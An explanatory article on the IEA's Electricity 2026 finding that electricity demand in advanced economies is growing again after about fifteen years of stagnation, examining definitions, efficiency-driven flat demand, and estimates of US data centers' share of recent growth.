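# The return of electricity demand growth in advanced economies, from the IEA's Electricity 2026

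## What the IEA reported and how it counts electricity demand

Electricity demand is the electricity that a country's homes, offices, factories and vehicles use in a year. The usual unit for whole countries is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is one billion kilowatt-hours. World demand rises almost every year, but in the richer countries as a group it hardly rose for about fifteen years. In February 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported that this flat period is over. The IEA is an intergovernmental organization with 32 member countries that gathers energy statistics and publishes forecasts.

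The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) is the latest in a yearly series on the world's power systems and markets, with forecasts of demand, supply and carbon dioxide emissions by region. It looks five years ahead, to 2030, while earlier editions looked three. Its summary, the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, reports that growth in advanced economies "is accelerating again after 15 years of stagnation". The agency attributes the stagnation to more efficient equipment and changes in industry, and lists data centers, electric vehicles, air conditioners and heat pumps among the things now increasing demand. How much each contributes is harder to say and depends on the definitions used.

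### The size of the return

World electricity demand was 28,199 TWh in 2025, 3% more than the year before, and the IEA forecasts that it will grow by 3.6% a year to 33,594 TWh in 2030. Most of the increase is in emerging economies, especially China. Advanced economies accounted for only about 5% of demand growth over the previous decade, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Their share of growth was 17% in 2024 and almost 20% in 2025, and the agency expects it to stay near 20% through 2030. Electricity demand in these economies grew by 1.6% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

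The table's last column converts those shares into amounts, which are easier to judge, by multiplying the world increase by the group's share. The amounts are only as exact as the rounded shares.

| Period | World increase per year (TWh) | Advanced economies' share | Their increase per year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2025, average | about 700 | about 5% | about 35 |
| 2024 | 1,152 | 17% | about 195 |
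| 2025 | 808 | almost 20% | about 160 |
| 2026–2030, forecast average | 1,079 | near 20% | about 215 |

Electricity demand in advanced economies grew by an average of about 35 TWh a year over the decade, or about 350 TWh in total. Growth in 2024 and 2025 alone came to about 355 TWh, so within rounding, all of the decade's growth occurred in its last two years. This is good evidence for the IEA's account of a long flat period followed by a sudden return to growth.

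The rise from 17% to almost 20% is much weaker support. Advanced economies added less demand in 2025 than in 2024, and their share of global demand growth rose only because growth elsewhere slowed even more. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* records that India's demand grew by just 1.4% in 2025, after an early monsoon cut the use of air conditioners and farm pumps, and that growth in Southeast Asia dropped from 8.6% to about 3%. The agency writes there that the shift to growth became apparent in 2025, although the increase in advanced economies was larger in 2024.

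Two years is also a short period, and weather raised demand in both, with a hot summer in the United States in 2024 and a cold winter there and in Europe in 2025. Counting from 2020 gives a longer period and a share of 10%, but part of any rise from that base is recovery from the first year of the pandemic. The case for a lasting return to growth therefore depends heavily on the forecast, in which advanced economies add about six times as much demand each year as they did over the past decade. The IEA has not backed away from that forecast. Its mid-year update, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), put growth for 2026 at close to 2% in both the United States and the European Union.

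The same update, the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), raised the world total for 2025 by about 400 TWh from the February figure, to 28,600 TWh, but left growth at 3%. The revision is more than twice the demand that all the advanced economies added that year, so the difference between totals from two editions will mostly reflect the revision.

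### Net demand

The February totals are for what the IEA calls net demand, which excludes the electricity that power plants use themselves. The IEA's *Electricity information* (2026), the handbook to its electricity database, counts fuel handling, cooling-water plant, lighting, workshops and on-site administrative buildings as part of this use. Gross production is the output at the generators' terminals, and net production is what remains after the plant's own use. Cables and transformers then lose some more on the way to the customer. The IEA's *Electricity overview* (2018), a set of training slides, gives an expected range of about 5% to 15% for those losses.

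World generation in 2025 was 32,001 TWh, which exceeded demand by 3,802 TWh, or 12% of generation. Power plants probably don't use that much electricity themselves, so the demand figures seem to exclude grid losses too, although the IEA's note on the definition mentions only the plants' own use.

Leaving out own use suits a question about who is using more electricity. A coal plant has mills, pumps and fans to run and a solar farm has very little, so a country that swaps coal for solar lowers its power plants' own consumption without any customer using less. A measure that included own use would show that as falling demand. The IEA changed its definition with this edition, and its totals therefore do not line up with those in earlier ones. (Grid operators often use "net demand" for something else, namely demand minus the output of wind and solar.)

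The choice between generation and net demand makes little difference to growth rates. In 2025, world generation grew by 2.9% and net demand by 3.0%. The choice has more effect on shares, such as the percentage of a country's electricity used by data centers, since the same consumption is a larger share of a smaller total.

### Which countries count as advanced

The IEA defines advanced economies as the 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), plus Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania, the five European Union members outside the OECD. The group therefore has 43 countries and includes the entire European Union.

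The IEA classifies countries as advanced economies by OECD membership rather than income. Türkiye is a founding member, according to *Türkiye-OECD Relations*, from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Mexico joined in 1994, Chile in 2010, Colombia in 2020 and Costa Rica in 2021, according to the OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*. All five count as advanced economies, though their average incomes are far below those of the United States or Japan. Singapore and Taiwan are richer than much of the group but are outside the OECD, so the IEA counts the electricity used by their data centers and chip factories as demand in emerging economies.

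This matters because the claim of stagnation describes the group's total demand. Electricity demand normally grows where incomes are rising and many homes still have no air conditioner. If demand in Türkiye, Mexico and the other three grew during the fifteen flat years, demand in the rest of the group must have fallen, and "stagnation" understates the decline in the older rich countries. Now that the total is rising, it may overstate the return to growth in those countries, because some of the increase may be ordinary growth in middle-income countries that continued throughout.

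That second effect may have raised the group's demand growth in 2025, but it cannot account for most of it. In the IEA's tables, demand grew by 89 TWh in the United States and 23 TWh in the European Union, which together make up 112 of the group's roughly 160 TWh. That leaves about 50 TWh for all the other members, including Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom as well as the five countries in question.

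If the IEA added Colombia's demand only from 2020, the group's total would have jumped that year even if no one had used more electricity. The agency avoids this problem for the European Union by applying today's list of 27 members to every year, and it presumably treats the OECD the same way.

### Data centers, electrification and other growth

The IEA sorts electricity demand by sector, mainly buildings, industry and transport. These categories are sensible for accounting, but they don't separate the causes that people argue about. A more useful split divides demand growth into data centers, electrification and everything else.

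A data center is a building or site that houses servers and the equipment that cools them, whether the servers run artificial intelligence (AI) models or ordinary email. Electrification means using electricity for a task that previously used a fuel. *Electrification*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, gives the examples of a heat pump replacing a gas furnace and a battery bus replacing a diesel one. Other growth is the remainder, which comes from more air conditioners and appliances, new factories, more people, and weather.

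Air conditioning, the case most likely to confuse, counts as other growth because no fuel cooled the room before. Most new factories also count as other growth. A semiconductor plant runs on electricity from its first day, so its demand belongs there even if the company moved production from another country. A steelmaker that shuts a coal-fed blast furnace and melts scrap in an electric arc furnace is electrifying, because electricity replaces coal. When a cold winter makes existing heat pumps run longer, the extra demand is other growth because no one has switched from gas.

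The distinction also matters for total energy use. An electric car is two to four times as efficient as a combustion-engine car, according to the IEA's special report *Electrification*. A terawatt-hour of car charging therefore replaces two to four terawatt-hours of motor fuel, so total energy use falls while electricity demand rises. Electricity used by data centers and air conditioners brings no such fuel saving.

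The IEA often uses "electrification" more broadly. Its "electrification rate" is electricity's share of all the energy that reaches final users, about 23% worldwide in the special report and 21% for 2025 in the demand chapter. In buildings the rate rose from around 25% in 2000 to nearly 40% in 2025, which the IEA attributes mainly to the growing number of appliances and air conditioners. By this measure, every new air conditioner or server counts toward electrification. Insulating a gas-heated house also raises the rate, because the household burns less gas and electricity becomes a larger share of the energy it uses. In none of these cases does electricity replace a fuel. A reader who interprets the IEA's phrase "electrification of everything" using this rate could therefore count nearly all demand growth as electrification.

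Each sector can include demand from more than one of the three groups, and buildings mix them the most. The IEA counts data centers in the buildings sector, along with cooling, heat pumps and a large remainder of lighting, appliances and office equipment. Growth in buildings can therefore come from data centers, households replacing gas boilers with heat pumps, or a hot summer. The IEA expects buildings to account for 49% of global demand growth to 2030, with cooling, data centers and heat pumps together making up almost half of that share. Industry also mixes the groups, since it includes both electric boilers that replace gas ones and new battery plants. Transport matches a single group most closely, because most of its growth comes from electric vehicles.

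Published statistics don't allow these categories to be separated perfectly. A heat pump that replaces an old electric heater lowers electricity demand and displaces no fuel, yet it is counted with those that replace gas boilers. Industrial electrification is seldom reported separately. Other growth is what remains after subtracting the first two categories, so any error in them produces an equal and opposite error in other growth.

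### Share of growth and share of demand

A use's share of growth is its own increase divided by the net increase in total demand over the same years:

share of growth = (increase in one use) ÷ (increase in total demand)

Most of the confusion comes from the word "net". A hypothetical country might use 100 TWh in one year and 104 TWh a few years later.

| Use | Before (TWh) | After (TWh) | Change (TWh) | Share of growth |
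|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 5 | 8 | +3 | 75% |
| Electric cars and heat pumps | 3 | 5 | +2 | 50% |
| Other use in homes, shops and offices | 52 | 53 | +1 | 25% |
| Factories | 40 | 38 | −2 | −50% |
| Total | 100 | 104 | +4 | 100% |

The three growing uses have shares of 75%, 50% and 25%. These add up to 150% because the growing uses added 6 TWh, but the formula divides by the net increase of 4 TWh, which includes a 2 TWh fall in factory use. When factories are combined with homes, shops and offices as "other growth", the shares are 75% for data centers, 50% for electrification and −25% for other growth. The last share is negative because factory use fell by more than use in homes, shops and offices rose.

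If the factories' demand instead stays at 40 TWh, the country's demand grows by 6 TWh and the data centers' share of that growth falls to 50%, though nothing about the data centers has changed. If the factories' demand falls by 5 TWh, total demand grows by 1 TWh and the data centers' share is 300%. If it falls by 6 TWh, there is no net growth and the share is undefined. A very high share can therefore reflect weak industrial demand as much as rising demand from data centers. This can happen in the European Union, where industrial demand fell in 2022 and 2023.

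Dividing by the 6 TWh of gross increases would keep every share at or below 100%, but gross increases depend on how finely the statistician breaks down the total. If all factories count as one use, they show a loss of 2 TWh. Splitting them into a steel industry that lost 4 TWh and a chip industry that gained 2 TWh raises the gross increase from 6 to 8 TWh. The net increase doesn't depend on the breakdown, and it is also the figure headlines report.

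A share of demand growth is easy to mistake for a share of total demand. In the invented country, data centers account for 75% of the growth but use less than 8% of the electricity. Writers sometimes substitute the growth rate of data centers' own electricity use, here 60%, for either share.

A sector's growth rate, its share of demand growth and its share of total demand can differ widely, as world figures for 2025 show. The IEA reports that data centers' consumption grew by around 17%, or 70 TWh, which was about 9% of the roughly 800 TWh increase in world demand. These figures imply that data centers used around 480 TWh in the year, under 2% of world demand. Consumption by electric vehicles grew faster, by 38%, but the IEA describes the shares of both in total growth as relatively slim. The IEA also attributes about half of US growth in 2025 to data centers, which use far less than half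 of the country's electricity.

Electricity demand in the advanced economies as a group rose by roughly 160 TWh, or 1.6%, which implies total demand of about 10,000 TWh, more than a third of the world's. Although their demand is growing again, they account for a much smaller share of global demand growth than of global demand, and on the IEA's forecast this will still be true in 2030.

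## Why demand in advanced economies did not grow for fifteen years

Growth in US electricity use slowed for decades before it nearly stopped. Sales rose by more than 5% a year before the energy crises of the 1970s and by more than 2% a year in the early 1990s, according to *Why Is Electricity Use No Longer Growing?* (Nadel and Young, 2014), a white paper from the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), a nonprofit that promotes efficiency. From 2005 to 2019, demand grew by 0.1% a year, according to *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026), from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency.

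The IEA reports that electricity use per person has declined since about 2009 in many advanced economies, including Japan. By its figures, use per person peaked at 13,700 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in the United States in 2005 and at 6,410 kWh in the European Union in 2008. When a population is growing, total demand can stay flat even as use per person falls. Between 2007 and 2012, by Nadel and Young's figures, US sales fell by 0.37% a year while the population grew by 0.92%, so use per person fell by about 1.2% a year.

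The IEA expects both economies to pass their old peaks in consumption per person, the United States by 2030. Its 2030 forecast of 4,657 TWh for the United States equals 13,700 kWh per person for a population of 340 million, and its forecast of 2,787 TWh for the European Union equals 6,410 kWh per person for 435 million. But the United States already has slightly more than 340 million people, and the European Union has about 450 million. The agency may use a wider definition of consumption for its per-person figures than for its totals. If it doesn't, both economies would fall slightly short of their old peaks.

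### Where demand fell, stayed flat or kept growing

Fifteen years without growth describes advanced economies as a group better than it describes most individual countries. Electricity demand fell in 18 of the IEA's 30 member countries between 2010 and 2017, according to the IEA's *The mysterious case of disappearing electricity demand* (2019), yet demand in advanced economies as a whole grew by 0.3% a year. Growth in the remaining countries therefore slightly outweighed the declines. In Korea, for example, industry kept raising demand, even per person.

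The United Kingdom had one of the longest declines. According to Evans and Nam (2026), in *UK renewables enjoy record year in 2025*, its demand peaked in 2005 and did not rise in two consecutive years again until 2024 and 2025, when it reached 322 TWh. By then Britain was using over a fifth less than at the peak, according to Electric Insights' *AI and data centres push up Britain’s electricity demand*. The stagnation may not be over in the European Union, where industrial demand fell sharply in 2022 and 2023 and the IEA does not expect total demand to return to its 2021 level before 2028.

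When the flat period ended in the United States depends on the year from which growth is measured. The EIA finds growth of 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, but 2020 was a low point. *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, finds no growth from 2018 to 2023, then 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. By that measure, much of the growth since 2020 was recovery, and the flat period lasted about sixteen years, from the sales peak of 2007 until 2023. The IEA's figure of fifteen years is therefore about right for the United States but too short for the United Kingdom.

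### Activity and intensity

Electricity use is the product of two quantities:

electricity use = activity × electricity used per unit of activity

Activity might be hours of lighting, tonnes of steel or computing tasks. The electricity used per unit of activity is often called intensity. If activity grows by 2% a year and intensity falls by 2% a year, electricity use hardly changes, even though people have more light, steel or computing every year.

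Lighting is the simplest example. An LED bulb uses 85% less electricity than an incandescent one, according to *Evidence of a Decline in Electricity Use by U.S. Households* (Lucas Davis, 2017), so a 9-watt LED can replace a 60-watt incandescent. The table applies this to one billion lamps, each on for three hours a day, or 1,095 hours a year. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Lamps | Hours per lamp per year | Watts | Electricity per year (TWh) |
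|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent | 1,095 | 60 | 65.7 |
| LED | 1,095 | 9 | 9.9 |
| LED, on for twice as long | 2,190 | 9 | 19.7 |
| A later, better LED | 1,095 | 6 | 6.6 |

The switch to LEDs saves 56 TWh a year. Economists worry about a rebound effect, in which cheaper light leads people to use more, but most of the saving would remain even if hours of use doubled. The last row, which matters more for future demand, shows that cutting wattage by another third saves only about 3 TWh, because so little is left to save. Demand falls each year while bulbs are being replaced. Once the switch is complete, the saving remains but stops growing, so any growth in activity raises total demand again.

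Davis similarly estimated that one billion efficient bulbs, including compact fluorescents, would save US homes about 50 TWh a year, roughly enough to account for the 6% fall in household use per person between 2010 and 2015. In US Department of Energy modeling, lighting alone cut household use by 5%. Other explanations fit less well. Incomes rose, and electricity prices barely changed after inflation. Refrigerators and air conditioners last ten years or more, so more efficient models could not have replaced old ones quickly enough. The unusually hot summer of 2010 explains part of the drop, but household use per person fell in every season between 2005 and 2015.

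Still, 50 TWh is little more than 1% of US electricity use. Spread over five years, it offsets about 0.25 percentage points of growth a year. Home lighting therefore explains only a small part of the national plateau, although it explains much of the trend in household electricity use.

### How much each cause contributed

The largest estimate of efficiency's overall effect comes from the IEA's 2019 commentary, in which the agency calculated that demand in advanced economies would have grown by 1.6% a year from 2010 without efficiency improvements, instead of 0.3%. By 2017, measures adopted since 2000 were saving almost 1,800 TWh a year, around 20% of electricity use. Industry accounted for more than 40% of the slowdown, largely because of minimum standards for electric motors, which drive pumps, fans and machinery. Standards also covered 98% of refrigerators, whose total electricity use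 had fallen well below its 2009 peak.

The 1.6% figure comes from modeling a scenario that did not occur, and it depends on how much the modelers think equipment would have improved anyway. For the United States, Nadel and Young instead added up estimates of savings from separate policies for 2007 to 2012. Equipment standards saved about 0.6% of electricity use a year, utility efficiency programs 0.4% and building codes 0.2%. The total of 1.2% a year almost exactly matches the fall in electricity use per person. They call the total approximate, and it may count some savings twice, as when a utility subsidizes a product that a standard would soon have required.

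Their regression analysis also found that efficiency savings had a statistically significant effect on electricity use in homes and businesses but not in industry, where the IEA finds the largest savings. The regression covers only twenty years of national data, and the industrial figures were poor, so it is weak evidence against the IEA's finding. Both organizations also promote efficiency. The household evidence is firmer, because Davis reached a similar conclusion from sales data and from a separate count of bulbs.

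The effect of industrial restructuring is harder to separate from that of efficiency, since closing a factory and installing better motors both lower industrial demand. Heavy industry's share of industrial electricity use in advanced economies fell from around 53% in 2000 to under 45% in 2017. Over the same years, these economies' share of world steel production fell from 60% to 30%, and their share of aluminum production from around 60% to 25%. The steel and aluminum figures exaggerate the decline, because a share also falls when production grows elsewhere, as it did in China.

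US electricity sales to industry fell by 9% between 2000 and 2012, according to the EIA's *U.S. electricity sales have decreased in four of the past five years* (2013). Industry accounted for 30% of US electricity use in 2000, so the drop cut national demand by a little under 3% over twelve years, or just over 0.2% a year. That is about the same annual effect as household lighting, though over a longer period. Where production moved abroad, its electricity use moved too, so the fall in one country's demand was not a global saving. In Britain, offshoring is one of several known factors, along with product standards and better lighting, but the reasons electricity use stopped rising with the economy "are not fully understood", according to Carbon Brief's *UK electricity generation in 2018 falls to lowest level since 1994*.

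The 2008–09 recession had a large but brief effect. US industrial electricity use fell by 10% in 2009, a drop equal to 2–3% of national demand, and by 2013 it had still not returned to its 2007 level. A recession can explain such a drop, but not why growth fails to resume in the recovery. US electricity use was nearly the same in 2015 as in 2010, although the economy had grown by 11% (ACEEE, 2016). The pandemic explains even less of the plateau. It lowered demand in 2020, but the EIA's average growth of 0.1% a year is for a period that ends in 2019.

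Rooftop solar can make demand look flat when it is growing. A household that uses its own solar power buys less from the grid, so statistics based on sales show a fall even if the household uses as much electricity as before. In the United States this effect was small for most of the plateau. All on-site generation, including by factories, added an average of 0.09% of electricity use a year between 2007 and 2012. Koomey adds rooftop output back in and still finds zero growth from 2018 to 2023, so uncounted rooftop solar does not explain the US plateau. The effect is larger in Australia, where solar panels are much more common on homes.

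The correction may change how the revival looks, though. US growth slowed from 2.8% in 2024 to 2.1% in 2025 in the IEA's figures, whereas it picked up slightly in Koomey's. The two series also differ in other ways, but these two years are weak evidence that US growth is speeding up or slowing down.

Efficiency gains also had little new demand to offset. Electricity use for heat and transport in advanced economies grew by only 350 TWh between 2000 and 2017, about a fifth of what efficiency was saving by 2017. Only around 7% of households switched from fossil fuels to electricity for space and water heating, and electric cars were just 1.2% of car sales in 2019. Most homes already had a refrigerator, a washing machine and a television, so new appliances mostly replaced old ones that used more power.

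### The flat decade for data centers

Computing did not break this pattern for most of the 2010s, although it had seemed certain to. US data centers roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005. But from about 2010 their use barely grew, and it stayed at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

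The best-known study of the flat decade is *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, by Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2020. Official statistics on data centers' electricity use did not exist for the world or for most countries, so researchers had to estimate it. One common method was to scale up an old estimate using a measure of market growth, such as internet traffic. Estimates of this kind suggested that data centers' electricity use had doubled since 2010. Masanet and colleagues instead estimated how many servers, storage drives and network devices were in operation, how much electricity each type used, and how much more went to cooling in each kind of building.

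They estimated that the world's data centers used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%. The table shows the changes that produced this increase, using figures from Koomey (2020), *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, a summary by one of the co-authors.

| World data centers | Change from 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Computing tasks hosted (compute instances) | 6.5 times as many |
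| Servers needed per task | about one-fifth |
| Physical servers | 30% more |
| Energy intensity of servers | about one-fourth |
| Installed storage capacity | 26 times as much |
| Electricity per terabyte of storage | almost one-tenth |
| Total electricity per unit used by computing equipment | 25% less |
| Total electricity use | 6% more |

The change in the second row had the biggest effect on the number of servers. Many company servers had spent most of their time idle while still drawing power. Virtualization software lets several applications share one server, so 6.5 times as many tasks needed only 30% more servers. *How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) credits two other changes: better hardware, and the move from small in-house server rooms to large cloud facilities with efficient cooling. Together, these changes cut electricity per computing task by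 about 20% a year. The mechanism is the same as in lighting, but activity grew and intensity fell much faster.

The study suggested that known efficiency measures could hold electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of computing demand, but it did not predict that use would stay flat after that. Computing demand doubled about every three years in the 2010s, and at that pace the measures would have been enough until around 2021. Masanet and Lei also warned that AI might start to outpace the efficiency gains.

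In the United States, data centers' electricity use was already growing, from 76 TWh in 2018 to 176 TWh in 2023, by Shehabi and colleagues' estimate. The laboratory's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), lowers the earlier figures slightly and estimates 2024 use at 192 TWh. Both studies attribute much of the increase to accelerated servers, which contain graphics chips or other specialized processors for AI. Newer chips do more computing per unit of electricity, but each draws so much power, and companies have installed so many, that total use has still risen.

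AI servers are only part of the explanation. The number of servers in US data centers rose from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, when only 4.2 million were accelerated. The number of other servers therefore grew by more than 60% in six years, after the world's total had grown by only 30% in eight. Companies had saved electricity by closing half-idle server rooms and sharing servers in the cloud, but each company can make that move only once. The faster growth suggests that these savings were running out before AI became the main source of growth.

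Data centers can also save less electricity on cooling than they once could. Engineers measure overhead, such as cooling, by dividing a data center's total electricity use by the amount its computing equipment uses. The US average fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, and facilities for AI were already at about 1.15. Eliminating all the remaining overhead at these AI facilities, which is physically impossible, would save about 13% of their electricity. By comparison, data centers' total electricity use grew by 14% in 2024.

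### Which offsets still hold demand down

Between 2018 and 2023, the annual electricity use of US data centers rose by about 100 TWh, but total US use did not grow. All other uses combined must therefore have fallen by about the same amount, or roughly 2.5% of national demand. Differences in weather between the two years could account for some of this fall. Even so, the earlier causes of stagnation were probably still holding down demand in 2023, and growth in data centers was masking their effect.

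Some of the causes of flat demand have weakened since, or soon will. Efficient bulbs already made up 80% of US lighting sales by 2015, so households have already made most of the easy savings. The recession and the pandemic are over. Advanced economies have less heavy industry left to lose, and the IEA expects new factories to add to US demand through 2030. In the European Union, industrial demand was flat in 2025 rather than growing, so it could still fall further.

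Other factors still offset growth in demand. Efficiency standards keep lowering demand long after they take effect, because motors, refrigerators and air conditioners last for many years and owners replace them gradually. US utilities are still committing to efficiency programs, according to the EIA's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025). Rooftop solar reduces purchases from the grid by more each year.

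The demand that these savings have to offset has changed more than the savings themselves. In 2019 the IEA projected that efficiency would keep holding demand back in advanced economies, with growth of only 0.7% a year to 2040. In 2025 demand grew at more than twice that rate. The sources of new demand also differ between countries. In the United Kingdom, estimates from the grid operator's scenarios for 2025 put the increase from new electric vehicles at 2.0 TWh, against 0.4 TWh from data centers and 0.2 TWh from heat pumps, out of a total rise of 4 TWh.

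Demand can therefore keep growing while efficiency improves, as long as new uses add more demand than the remaining savings remove. This growth is less secure than it would be if the old offsets had ended permanently. In the United States, if electricity use outside data centers is still shrinking in a year of normal weather, a slowdown in data center construction could bring the plateau back.

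## The United States in 2024 and 2025

US electricity demand rose from 4,029 TWh in 2023 to 4,142 TWh in 2024 and 4,231 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's February report. Demand grew by 113 TWh (2.8%) in 2024 and 89 TWh (2.1%) in 2025. The agency links the 2024 increase partly to a hot summer, and the 2025 increase to data centers, a cold winter and a strong economy.

### Data centers' share of the growth

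The IEA's *Global Energy Review*, published in April 2026, attributes "around half" of the 89 TWh increase in 2025 to data centers, the best-known estimate of their share. That is about 45 TWh, though "around half" could mean anything from perhaps 45% to 55%, or 40 to 49 TWh. The rest came from homes, industry and transport, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (Razzouk, 2026).

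Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's latest estimate is close to the IEA's. Smith and colleagues put data centers' use at 192 TWh in 2024 and estimate that it grew by 22%, or about 42 TWh, in 2025, which was 47% of the growth in national demand. The two estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The laboratory describes the IEA's earlier projections for US data centers as using a method broadly consistent with its own. If the figures for server shipments are wrong, both estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

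The US figure is at least consistent with the IEA's worldwide increase of 70 TWh. A US increase of 45 TWh leaves 25 TWh for the rest of the world, a plausible rise of roughly 11%.

The laboratory's figures also allow the same calculation for 2024, when data centers' use grew by 14%, or about 24 TWh.

| TWh | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in US demand | 113 | 89 | 202 |
| Increase at data centers | 24 | 42 | 66 |
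| Increase in all other uses | 89 | 47 | 136 |
| Data centers' share of growth | 21% | 47% | 33% |

Data centers therefore accounted for about a fifth of demand growth in 2024 and nearly half in 2025. Their share rose because they added 18 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, while all other uses added 42 TWh less. If other uses had added as much in 2025 as in 2024, the 42 TWh that data centers added in 2025 would have been 32% of total growth.

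US electricity use outside data centers fell by about 100 TWh between 2018 and 2023, then rose by 89 TWh in 2024 alone. Growth in 2024, the year it returned, therefore came mostly from outside data centers. The finding that data centers accounted for half of growth applies to only one year. Over the whole revival, their share was nearer a third.

### How researchers estimate data centers' use

No US agency has totaled utilities' electricity sales to data centers, so researchers estimate data centers' electricity use based on the equipment inside them, as Masanet and colleagues did for data centers worldwide.

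The standard US example is the estimate by Shehabi and colleagues of 176 TWh for 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. In simplified form, the calculation for servers has three steps:

servers in use = servers in use last year + shipments − retirements

average power = (operating power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

electricity per year = servers in use × average power × 8,760 hours × overhead ratio

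Retirements are based on an assumed lifetime, so a server shipped in 2020 with a five-year life leaves the count in 2025. Utilization is a server's average load over the year as a share of its maximum. The overhead ratio adds cooling and power losses, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

The second step has the largest effect on AI servers. A hypothetical server has a rated power of 10 kilowatts, the maximum on the manufacturer's specification sheet, but draws 7 kilowatts when it is working. The table uses the laboratory's overhead ratio of 1.145 for AI facilities. For inference servers, which answer users' requests, it uses the 20% utilization the laboratory expects by 2030.

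| Work | Utilization | Idle power (kW) | Average power (kW) | Electricity per year, with overhead (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training AI models | 80% | 2 | 6.0 | 60 |
| Inference | 20% | 2 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Inference, higher assumptions | 30% | 3 | 4.2 | 42 |

The same machine uses twice as much electricity for training as for inference. The last row applies the laboratory's own alternative assumptions, which raise the result by 40%, from 30 to 42 TWh a year for a million such servers.

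Little measured data is available to decide between those rows. Shehabi and colleagues assumed 40% utilization for inference, on the advice of people in the industry. Other industry experts later told the laboratory that the true level was much lower, because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many idle otherwise. Smith and colleagues therefore cut the assumption to the level of ordinary company servers, which reaches 20% only in 2030. They assumed that idle servers draw 20% of their rated maximum power, which matches measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some experts thought the share could reach 50% in commercial AI data centers, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a chip manufacturer supported the lower figure but couldn't say whether it would hold once customers had installed the machines.

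Shipments are uncertain too. The laboratory buys its figures from market research firms, which estimate shipments partly from sales revenue and an estimated average price. Chips that Google, Amazon and Meta design for themselves are especially hard to track. The laboratory's main source gives only a worldwide count for these chips, and Smith and colleagues assign all of them to the United States, although Google runs some of its chips in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. That assumption can only make the US figure too high. The 2025 shipment data cover only the first three quarters, so the 22% growth rate is partly a projection.

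The total is at least physically plausible. The average overhead ratio in 2024 was 1.45, so about 132 TWh of the 192 TWh went to computing equipment and 60 TWh to cooling and power losses. Spread over 30.9 million servers, 132 TWh is a constant draw of about 490 watts each, including a share of storage and networking. That is reasonable for a mix of mostly ordinary servers and some AI servers that use much more power.

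Revisions are another indication of the possible error. The newer report's 192 TWh and 14% growth rate imply about 168 TWh for 2023, which is 8 TWh less than the original estimate. This 5% correction is small for a total of this kind, but it equals a third of the growth in the following year. Subtracting the old figure for 2023 from the new one for 2024 therefore gives growth of 16 TWh instead of 24 TWh. The old figure still appears, for instance, in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026).

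Estimates from other organizations differ by more. Smith and colleagues report that analysts at the Electric Power Research Institute, Goldman Sachs and Boston Consulting Group, among others, estimate that US data centers used about 150 to 200 TWh in 2023. That range is wider than any estimate of the growth in demand from data centers in 2025.

The EIA's 2026 long-term outlook suggests a lower level again. It estimates that servers alone used 7% of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025. Commercial customers use roughly 35% of US electricity, or close to 1,500 TWh, so 7% is a little over 100 TWh. Overhead and networking take about 35% of a data center's electricity in the laboratory's model, and adding them to the EIA's figure gives about 160 TWh. Storage would raise that somewhat, but hardly to the 234 TWh that the laboratory's growth rate implies for 2025. The EIA's model may leave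 out some servers that the laboratory includes. Even so, two parts of the same federal department appear to differ by tens of terawatt-hours on data centers' electricity use.

### A federal survey

The EIA plans to replace these estimates with reported figures. In March 2026 the EIA (2026) began voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. It identified 196 companies with data centers there and asked each to report on at least one site. In a letter to senators, the EIA's administrator called the pilots a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey, and planned a second round in at least three more states.

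The agency proposed the national survey on November 27, 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, with about 1,400 respondents filing once a year. The agency justified the proposal by saying that no existing source comprehensively measures data centers' energy use. The notice does not specify whether companies would have to answer. The public can comment until January 26, 2027.

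The EIA would first run the survey in 2027, asking about 2026. Because a growth rate needs two years of data, the first measured rate would be for 2027, and the increase in 2025 will likely always be an estimate.

### Evidence from electricity sales

Until then, the best outside check is the EIA's data on electricity sales, which come from utilities and do not rely on server counts. The EIA classes data centers mainly as commercial customers, along with shops, offices, schools and hospitals.

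Commercial consumption grew by 2.9% in 2025 and industrial consumption by 0.7%, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026), citing EIA figures. The commercial increase was about 42 TWh, on a base of about 1,450 TWh. This matches the laboratory's estimate for data centers alone and is slightly below the 45 TWh implied by the IEA's "around half".

If the data-center estimates are right, all other US commercial buildings combined used no more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. This is possible, since better lighting and equipment kept their demand down for years. But the colder winter and growing economy in 2025 should have raised their demand.

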